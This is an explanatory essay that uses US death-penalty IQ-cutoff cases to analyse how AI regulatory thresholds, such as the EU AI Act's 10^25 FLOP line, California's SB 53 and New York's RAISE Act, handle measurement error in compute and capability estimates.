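# Setting Regulatory Capability Thresholds That Account for Measurement Error

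## IQ cutoffs, AI thresholds and the problem they share

A bright-line threshold is a fixed value that changes someone's legal or policy duties once a measurement crosses it. Governments and companies now set such thresholds for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, in most cases places extra duties on the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Other thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Any measurement or estimate of either kind of quantity will have some error.

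American courts have dealt with the same difficulty since 2002 in death penalty cases, where an IQ score of 70 helps decide which prisoners a state may execute. Judges have had to rule on how precise an IQ test is, whether a prisoner tried hard enough on it, and what to do when several scores differ. Little published work applies those rulings to AI, so most of the lessons for AI are inferences from the cases.

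An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a murder he committed in 1997. He had scored 72 on an IQ test. Alabama now exempts a prisoner from execution if he proves, among other things, that his IQ is 70 or below, so Smith's score alone puts him two points above the cutoff. But according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the person who gave the test had testified that Smith's IQ could be as low as 69 or as high as 75.

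A hypothetical developer estimates that training a new model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth below the European threshold of 10²⁵. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission's guidelines allow such estimates an error of 30 percent, and 30 percent more than 8 × 10²⁴ is 1.04 × 10²⁵. The developer's number, like Smith's, is on one side of the threshold, but its margin of error extends to the other.

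### *Atkins v. Virginia*

The IQ cutoff entered American constitutional law through the case of Daryl Atkins, whom a Virginia jury convicted of the 1996 abduction, robbery and murder of Eric Nesbitt. A defence psychologist tested Atkins and reported an IQ of 59. The state's expert, who gave him no intelligence test, judged his intelligence to be at least average. The jury sentenced him to death, and Virginia's highest court refused to reduce the sentence "merely because of his IQ score". It relied on *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had held that the Constitution allowed the execution of people with intellectual disability, as long as the jury could weigh the disability as a mitigating factor.

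In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced the weighing of intellectual disability at sentencing with a prohibition. It held, six to three, that the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" bars the execution of people with intellectual disability, which the opinion called "mental retardation". The majority first cited the state legislatures that had been banning such executions since the late 1980s, and it gave more weight to the steady direction of that change than to the number of states.

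It then gave its own reasons. Retribution should match blame, and people who reason poorly and struggle to control their impulses are less to blame. Deterrence depends on people understanding the threat of execution and acting on it. Wrongful conviction was also a risk, since defendants with intellectual disability may confess to crimes they did not commit, give their lawyers less help and make poor witnesses. All of these reasons concern a condition and its effects on conduct, and a test score is only evidence of that condition.

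For the condition itself the Court turned to clinical definitions with three parts:

1. significantly subaverage intellectual functioning;
2. significant limits in adaptive functioning, meaning how a person copes with everyday life, in at least two areas such as communication, self-care or work;
3. onset before the age of 18.

A person must meet all three. IQ bears mainly on the first, and the opinion gave no single number for it. One footnote put the usual cutoff at an IQ "between 70 and 75 or lower".

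The opinion banned executing a category of people but left the states to define it. As Justice Samuel Alito recounted in his dissent in *Hamm*, states needed definitions that a court could administer, and IQ became central to the legal test because clinicians already relied on it as their main criterion for diagnosis. Within months, Alabama's courts settled on an IQ of 70 or below, together with the other two parts, and required the prisoner to prove all three by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Atkins*, had preferred to leave the matter to judges and juries who knew the particular offender and crime.

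Three later cases deal with measurement. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court struck down a Florida rule that barred prisoners from presenting other evidence of disability unless they had an IQ score of 70 or less. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it held that a Texas court could not discount the lower end of a score's range of error because the prisoner had probably been depressed or making little effort. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), it agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but dismissed the case without doing so.

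### What an IQ score measures, and how exactly

An IQ score places a person relative to the rest of the population. Test designers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is about 15 points. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people score 70 or below and about 4.8 percent score 75 or below, so raising the cutoff from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the group it covers. Smith's score of 72 is at the third percentile.

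Measurement error concerns differences between one person's own results, whereas the standard deviation describes differences between people. If Smith could take the same test a thousand times, each time fresh and with no memory of the last, his scores would still vary. The Court in *Hall* listed causes such as the test-taker's health, the place of the test, the examiner's manner, judgment calls in the marking and lucky guesses. Smith's *true score* is the average over all those imagined sittings.

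The term "true score" is slightly misleading. A flaw that affects every sitting in the same way would also affect the average, which is why the Court warned in *Hall* that even a run of similar scores does not settle how well a person's mind works. The true score is the best estimate this test could give of Smith's intellectual ability, but it may still be wrong.

The *standard error of measurement*, or SEM, is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. The smaller the SEM, the more a court can learn from a single score. *Hall* cites average SEMs of 2.16 points for the fourth edition of the Wechsler scale for adults and 2.30 points for the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, both widely used tests. The test on which Smith scored 72 had an SEM of 3 points.

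A psychologist can use the SEM to build a *confidence interval*, a range around the observed score that would contain the true score in a stated share of cases. One SEM on either side gives about 68 percent, and two give about 95 percent. Smith's range of 69 to 75, whose lower end the courts argued over for years, uses one SEM, the less cautious of these two customary choices. Using two would widen the range to 66 to 78.

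The percentage describes how often the method succeeds over many test-takers. The odds for one prisoner also depend on what else the court knows about him. As Justice Alito stressed in *Hamm*, values near the middle of the range are better guesses than those at the ends, so a range of 69 to 75 does not justify concluding that Smith's true score is 69. But a two-point gap proves little, because with an SEM of 3 and errors that follow a bell curve, a man whose true score is exactly 70 would score 72 or higher in about one sitting out of four.

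### Lines drawn on AI models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Regulators use such rules widely. For instance, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones. With a threshold, small firms avoid burdens they could not carry, an agency can concentrate on a few cases, and people know in advance whether the extra duties apply to them. Thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, because most risks rise gradually while the duties arrive all at once.

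Having no fixed cutoff also causes problems. *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* (2014), a commentary in a psychiatry journal, predicted potentially endless contests between expert witnesses after *Hall*, because more would depend on clinical judgment. Avoiding such contests is the standing argument for a numerical cutoff, and it would apply equally to AI. If every developer could argue from scratch about whether its model was dangerous, the best-funded experts might decide the outcome.

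Two kinds of threshold matter most for AI. The first, a *compute threshold*, is set on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. It is convenient mainly because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Bommasani and colleagues add that the methods for measuring compute are fairly authoritative, but they consider it a weak guide to risk and recommend using it at most as an easy first filter. The AI Act uses its own threshold in a somewhat similar way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, but allows the developer to argue otherwise.

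A *capability threshold* is a set level of ability in a model, for example at finding exploitable weaknesses in software. AI companies write these thresholds into frontier safety policies, their published commitments to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level. Capability thresholds come much closer to the actual worry. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and Bommasani and colleagues leave open which tests are trustworthy.

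The IQ cases bear more directly on capability thresholds than on compute thresholds. An IQ test, like a capability test, infers an ability from a sample of performance. Training compute is an input, so measuring it is more like counting a pupil's years of schooling than testing the pupil. For compute thresholds, the IQ cases are relevant only to the narrower question of how to treat an estimate whose margin of error includes the threshold.

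### Where the two settings match and differ

The IQ column below is based on the court decisions. Much of the AI column is inference, especially the entries on motives, which error is worse, and repetition.

| | IQ cutoff of 70 | AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants which score | The prisoner gains from a low score, the state from a high one | The developer usually gains from a low result; the public needs an accurate one |
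| Which error is worse | A score too high, which can lead to an unlawful execution | A result too low, which lets a risky model escape its duties |
| Who bears the burden | The prisoner, in Alabama and elsewhere | In the EU, the developer above the compute line and the Commission below it |
| How well the test is understood | About a century of use, with published error figures | Compute fairly well; capability tests poorly |
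| How cheaply it can be repeated | Slow, and practice can raise later scores | Often easy to rerun on an unchanged model, though large tests cost more |

Developers want low results only on tests that trigger duties, and may be glad to advertise high scores in coding or mathematics. Tests are also usually much easier to repeat on a model than on a person. Freddie Hall, the prisoner in the Florida case, had nine IQ evaluations in 40 years. A developer can ask an unchanged model the same questions nine times in a day and start each run without any memory of the one before, which is close to the imagined series of sittings that defines a true score. Trials that need human experts, such as a study of how much a model helps people with laboratory work, are far harder to repeat.

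The direction of the line matters most when applying the cases. A low score protects a prisoner, while a high score imposes duties on a developer, so a lesson about error often has to be reversed. After *Hall*, a court that sees a score slightly above 70 must consider the lower end of its error range (69 for Smith), because a person whom the Constitution protects may have scored too high by chance. A regulator who sees a compute estimate slightly below 10²⁵ would have to consider the upper end (1.04 × 10²⁵ for the developer).

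The analogy alone cannot settle whether the regulator *should* look there. The Supreme Court could use a constitutional ban to decide which mistake mattered more, and even then the burden of proof stayed with the prisoner. AI policy has no comparable text for ranking its two mistakes. A false trigger, in which a model truly under the line bears the duties, means in the EU spending on evaluations, incident reports and security that the law was not meant to require for that model. A missed trigger, in which a model truly over the line escapes the duties, could mean that a model capable of helping build a weapon is released without safeguards.

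That asymmetry is strong for a capability threshold, which is set at the dangerous capability itself, but much weaker for a compute threshold. A model trained with 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵, so missing one model by so small a margin does little harm. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The case for leaning toward caution is therefore stronger for capability thresholds.

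Prisoners and developers have the same motive to score low. A prisoner can answer badly on purpose, and a developer can test half-heartedly. A prisoner who successfully fakes a low score escapes execution, but his conviction stands and the state can keep him in prison. When a developer's weak testing succeeds, a model that should trigger the threshold doesn't, which is the error the threshold exists to prevent. A regulator would therefore be wrong to treat suspiciously low scores as patiently as courts do.

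## Choosing what to measure and what crossing the line triggers

A government that wants extra safeguards on dangerous AI models needs a way to identify those models. It usually chooses a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to measure than the danger and tends to rise with it. Proxies introduce an error that careful measurement cannot remove. A developer could count its training compute exactly and still not know whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. A margin of error around the compute figure accounts for mistakes in the count, but not for how imperfectly compute predicts danger. Regulators therefore need to choose a proxy before considering how precisely to measure it.

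### A condition or a number

The judges in the IQ cases disagreed about how far a proxy may decide a case. In *Hall*, the majority wrote that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". Justice Sonia Sotomayor repeated the phrase in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm* opinions. She defended the lower court's ruling for Joseph Smith, even though all five of his IQ scores were above 70. When scores are that close to the cutoff, she argued, a court has to look at how the person copes, and courts must accept long hearings to avoid executing someone whom the Constitution protects. She also cited the American Psychiatric Association's manual, under which an IQ score alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

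Justice Alito's dissent argued that *Atkins* had created a rule for a whole category of people, and that different judges can apply such a rule evenly only if the category has clear criteria. Without a definite role for IQ, he wrote, the hearings would be "little more than battles of experts". The lower courts in Smith's case had admitted that the outcome largely depended on which expert the judge believed.

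Sotomayor replied that one of the methods Alito found acceptable allowed an expert to judge where a prisoner's scores cluster, so experts would keep their influence anyway. That is a fair answer about experts, but it doesn't address a better argument that Alito made in a footnote. The ban rests largely on reduced blame, and evidence about daily life, such as how much a man earned or whether he cooked his own food, may be a weaker guide to blame than the IQ score.

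The comparison with AI regulation is an inference, but the two cases have a similar structure. Judges use IQ as evidence of disability, which they treat as a reason to think someone less blameworthy, much as regulators use compute as evidence of capability, which they treat as a reason to expect harm. A regulator who gave up numbers and looked at "everything" could easily end up relying on something worse than compute, such as a developer's reputation. But a regulator with only a number cannot tell when it has stopped tracking the danger. A sensible law would include both a number, so that developers know whether they have crossed the threshold, and a separate statement of what the number is meant to detect.

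### The triggers now in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has this two-part form. Its extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A separate provision presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can contest the presumption in that notice. Unless it succeeds, it must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

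California's threshold is ten times higher and does not depend on what the model can do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to and intends to use that much compute, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

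The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. The threshold and the duties it triggers were therefore partly the result of bargaining.

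SB 53 also requires a company's safety framework to explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must have these capability thresholds, but lets those companies choose the thresholds and the tests.

New York's original RAISE Act used a different design. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made from them by *distillation* if the compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

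The amended version follows California closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same 10²⁶ line, and its definition does not mention cost or distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature also replaced a compute-based test with the $500 million revenue line for large developers, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

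New York's deadline for reporting incidents is unusual because its trigger allows for doubt. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. The compute definition has no similar provision, but a legislature could easily add one, so that the duties start when a developer has good reason to believe that its model is over the threshold.

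AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that, like the other two, covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026, but three proposals would attach much heavier consequences to crossing a threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared structure as a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety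 standards and, like the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations for checks.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

The frontier safety policies of the three best-known American developers describe capability thresholds in words, without scores. The examples here come from the 2025 versions. The companies revise their policies often, and Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set one threshold at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Models that crossed it needed stronger security and tighter controls on use. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had a "High" level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and required safeguards before release.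 Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used "critical capability levels", one of which covered models that could help attackers with modest resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

Phrases like "significant help" and "meaningful help" leave much to the judgment of the people interpreting the test results, who in each case work for the company.

| Rule | Quantity and value | What crossing triggers | Allowance for error |
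|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to evaluate, report and secure the model | None in the Act; Commission guidelines allow 30 percent |
| California SB 53, any frontier developer | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | None in the definition |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | As above, plus yearly revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework; regular risk summaries | None in the definition |
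| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same compute and revenue lines | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant weapons help to people with basic technical training | Stronger security and controls on use | No figure, but the model had to be sufficiently below the line |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices with known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release | No figure; an internal safety group weighed the evidence |
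| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to attackers that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security and safeguards | No figure, but an earlier alert threshold gave warning |

The table's only numerical allowance for measurement error applies to the quantity that developers can measure best. For capability tests, the companies described their allowances in words without giving a number, although the error there is probably much larger.

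### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability and risk, and it is a definite quantity that developers know early and outsiders can check. No other available measure combines those features. But Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy, so they proposed that a compute threshold should only trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The results should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

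Sara Hooker disputed even that limited role in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, but policymakers who set a fixed threshold assume they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a very large model from 2023 that much smaller models outperformed within about a year.

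New York's amendment to the RAISE Act shows how this problem can arise in law. Suppose a company spends $6 million distilling a frontier model into a small one, using 10²⁴ operations. The original act would have explicitly covered distilled models like this one. Under the amended definition, the small model is a hundred times below the compute threshold, even if it has kept most of the frontier model's dangerous abilities.

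Hooker's criticism is more serious for some uses of compute than for others. It would be close to fatal if compute alone decided which models could be sold. If compute is only a first filter, the criticism shows only that dangerous models will sometimes fall below the threshold. The remedy is a second way to cover those models, such as New York's abandoned distillation clause or the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. The Commission may consider the model's benchmark results and number of business users, among other things. Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument if a compute filter is paired with a second test like these, but Hooker's criticism largely stands if it isn't.

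### Capability, risk or the size of the developer

A capability threshold avoids Hooker's objection, because a small model that can help build a weapon counts just as a large one does, but the capability is hard to test. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is difficult to measure and changes too quickly for legislation. He concluded that government should rely on competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. These verifiers may produce better tests, but someone would still have to decide what result counts as crossing the line, and verifiers who compete for developers' business would have some reason to be lenient.

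A *risk threshold* limits expected harm itself, for example by capping the yearly probability of an accident that kills more than a given number of people. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long used such limits. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered risk thresholds the most principled basis for a decision but doubted that anyone could yet estimate AI risks reliably. They proposed that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds.

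Errors can compound when a risk estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. To estimate the risk that a model contributes to a biological attack, an analyst might multiply the chance that someone attempts one, the chance that the model's help is decisive, and the chance that the attack then succeeds. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

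SB 53 puts numbers on the severity of a catastrophic risk but not on its probability. It defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition describes probability only as "foreseeable and material", so two honest companies could apply it to the same model and disagree.

Developer size, by contrast, is easy to measure but only an indirect measure of danger. Accountants know how to establish revenue, and counting affiliates together stops a company from splitting itself up to stay below the threshold. A size threshold also spares firms that could not afford to comply. Such thresholds have spread quickly. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, used the same $500 million figure, according to ArcaMax, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules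 for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements in the July version of the FRONTIER Act that grew with the size of the developer.

Looking at the company can also be justified on principle. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that many of the dangers come from how a developer works, including its security and in-house use of models, and that a rule about single models captures this badly. They suggested spending on AI research as a possible trigger.

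Revenue is a weaker choice than research spending for this purpose. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and have to publish a transparency report but no safety framework under California's law. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in February stays outside the large-developer duties until the following January. Those duties apply only to developers that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds, so an error or delay in measuring either one is enough to exempt a developer. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

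### Lines that open an inquiry and lines that end it

How much error a threshold can tolerate depends on what happens to those who cross it. This issue was central to Smith's case. In 2023 the federal appeals court held that he met the intelligence part of the disability test because the error range for his lowest score extended down to 69. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2024 as unclear, and the appeals court then rejected any rule that such a range could prove disability by itself. Alito still objected in *Hamm* that the judges had found only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or below, although Smith had to prove that it was.

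The possibility that a true score lies across the threshold is a good reason to look further but a poor reason to decide a case. In *Moore*, the prisoner's IQ range of 69 to 79 required the Texas court to consider evidence about his daily life, but it did not settle the case in his favor.

A generous first cutoff reduces the chance of missing someone who should qualify. If a test has a standard error of 3 points and normally distributed errors, a cutoff of 70 will miss a man whose true score is 68 about 25 percent of the time. If every score up to 75 leads to a fuller hearing, the chance of missing him falls to about 1 percent. But a man whose true score is 74 then has a 63 percent chance of landing under the line, up from 9 percent. That would be intolerable if the score settled the matter. When it leads only to a hearing, the state loses some time and money, and the hearing can still reach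 the right result.

A regulator can apply the same reasoning to AI with a rule. Let *M* be the loss from missing a dangerous model and *F* the loss from a false trigger. Imposing the consequence is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). Suppose *M* is 100. If crossing the line means one more evaluation, and *F* is 1, the regulator should act on a probability of about 1 percent. If crossing it keeps a useful model off the market, and *F* is 50, the probability has to exceed one-third. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, weaker evidence would be enough to justify a lighter consequence.

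This tolerance applies only to false triggers, because later evidence can clear a model that a filter wrongly catches, while a model that the filter misses may never be examined again. Similarly, under Florida's old rule, a score of 71 ended a prisoner's claim, while a prisoner who scored 70 still had to prove the rest of it.

SB 53 resembles Florida's rule with the sides reversed. A model above 10²⁶ operations triggers some fairly light duties for its developer, and a large developer must then assess what the model can do. A model at 9 × 10²⁵ triggers none of these requirements, however capable it is. Because the duties are light, a false trigger does little harm, so California could have set its line lower or added a way to cover models below it. The exact position of the EU's filter matters less, because the Commission can also consider models below it.

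Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would take more care because it combines two decisions. The first is which developers have to apply, and a low threshold on a rough measure such as compute is good enough for that. The second is whether to refuse approval, which could stop a company from releasing a model it spent years and billions of dollars on. Compute is far too weak a ground for refusal, and so is a single capability score unless the regulator knows how large the score's error is.

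## Estimating training compute and its margin of error

A compute threshold works as a first filter only if developers can tell which side of it their models are on. Developers cannot directly measure the number of operations in a training run, so they have to calculate it from other quantities. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two ways of doing this. The Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

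### Two ways to calculate it

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP. *N* is the number of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and *L* is the number of seconds they ran. *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips reached.

The Commission's example, which it calls Model B, is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours of training. That makes *N* · *L* equal to 7.2 × 10⁸ GPU-seconds. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 percent:

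*C* ≈ (7.2 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The architecture-based method starts from the model and its data:

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. *D* is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token: two when the model processes the token, and four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Model A in the annex is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

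*C* ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Both models are far below 10²⁵. The Commission used them to help set a lower threshold of 10²³, which it uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose.

### Errors of measurement

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. It is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. In the hardware formula, a developer knows *N* and *L* from its own records and can look up *H*. It has to use the value of *H* for the number format used in training, because a chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Utilisation (*U*) is harder to determine. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent in language model training, and any error in *U* produces the same percentage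 error in *C*. Model B would have used 4.3 × 10²² FLOP at 20 percent utilisation and 1.3 × 10²³ at 60 percent. A developer can measure utilisation in its own training run, but an outsider often has to guess.

The architecture formula can be very accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. But many models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models *P* should include only the active ones. If a model has 400 billion parameters but activates 40 billion per token, using the full number overstates its compute tenfold.

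Timing is another source of error, because the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run starts. If the chips run more slowly than planned but the developer trains on the same data, the run takes longer and the total compute hardly changes. The total does change if the developer adds data or further training. Erben and colleagues put later training at about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and an estimate that covered only the main run would have missed that share.

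The two methods also give different results. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work in which the factor reached 2. If the hypothetical developer with an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP had used the other method and got a result 1.4 times as high, its estimate would have been 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The Commission lets developers choose their method, so a developer in this position could choose the one that gives the lower figure.

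The study recommends reporting both figures and comparing their average with the threshold. Its main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), but its annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower when the figures differ. For estimates of 7.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.44 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10²⁴. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to specify which average to use.

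### Disputes over what counts

Better measurement cannot settle what belongs in the total. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including training after the main run. It then gives more specific rules:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data (training data made by a model) that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
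| Generating samples that the developer then discards, if others from the batch go into training | Failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and exploratory research |
| Training the separate models whose weights (parameters) the developer merges into the final model | Training the parent model in distillation |
| Fine-tuning and other training that updates the model's parameters | Training reward models, which score a model's answers during its training |
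| | Safety tests and other evaluations |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

These rules can move a model across the threshold even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose a hypothetical model used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main run, 1.5 × 10²⁴ in later training and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data. The developer distilled it from a parent model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

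| How the developer counts | Total | Side of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's rules, synthetic data kept private | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Commission's rules, synthetic data published | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Commission's rules, private data, but with the parent model added | 4.05 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The developer could therefore get under the threshold by publishing its data, even though the model would be the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because, once it is published, nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude all synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

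The disagreement over combined models is larger still. Suppose a developer builds one model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, their compute is added together, which gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest amount for models assembled this way, which gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This tenfold difference is too large for any reasonable margin of error to cover.

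A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. That test divides one estimate by another. If each estimate could be off by 30 percent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18 to 62 percent when the calculated ratio is one-third.

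None of these rules covers compute spent after training, when people use the model. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it write 100 answers and pick the best. The second technique uses about 100 times as much compute per question but adds nothing to the training total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models might reach advanced capabilities this way, but consider this outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers. The omission is still a serious gap if the threshold is supposed to indicate what a model can do in practice.

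### The 30 percent margin

The guidelines require a developer to give an estimate that, in its "best judgement", is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If the developer reports *R*, the true figure should be between 0.7*R* and 1.3*R*. That range includes 10²⁵ whenever *R* is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ / 1.3) and 1.43 × 10²⁵ (10²⁵ / 0.7).

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Range at 30 percent | What the guidelines require |
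|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.8 × 10²⁴ | Monitor compute use |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Monitor compute use |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission |

As the last column shows, the duty depends on the estimate itself, and the guidelines have no separate rule for a range that includes the threshold. A developer whose initial estimate is below the threshold must closely monitor its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if the total reaches or will reach the threshold.

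A developer may also have to notify before training ends, if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. This could apply to some developers with estimates just under the threshold. For example, a company that reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and plans another round of training should probably notify. It is less clear whether a company must notify if it has finished training and is merely unsure how much compute it used. The duty seems to concern compute that a developer has yet to use, and the guidelines do not explain whether doubt about past compute can make meeting the threshold "reasonably likely".

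The margin also gives developers some room to choose a convenient figure. For a model that actually took 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would satisfy the 30 percent rule. However, the guidelines require developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which would make an obviously slanted estimate harder to defend.

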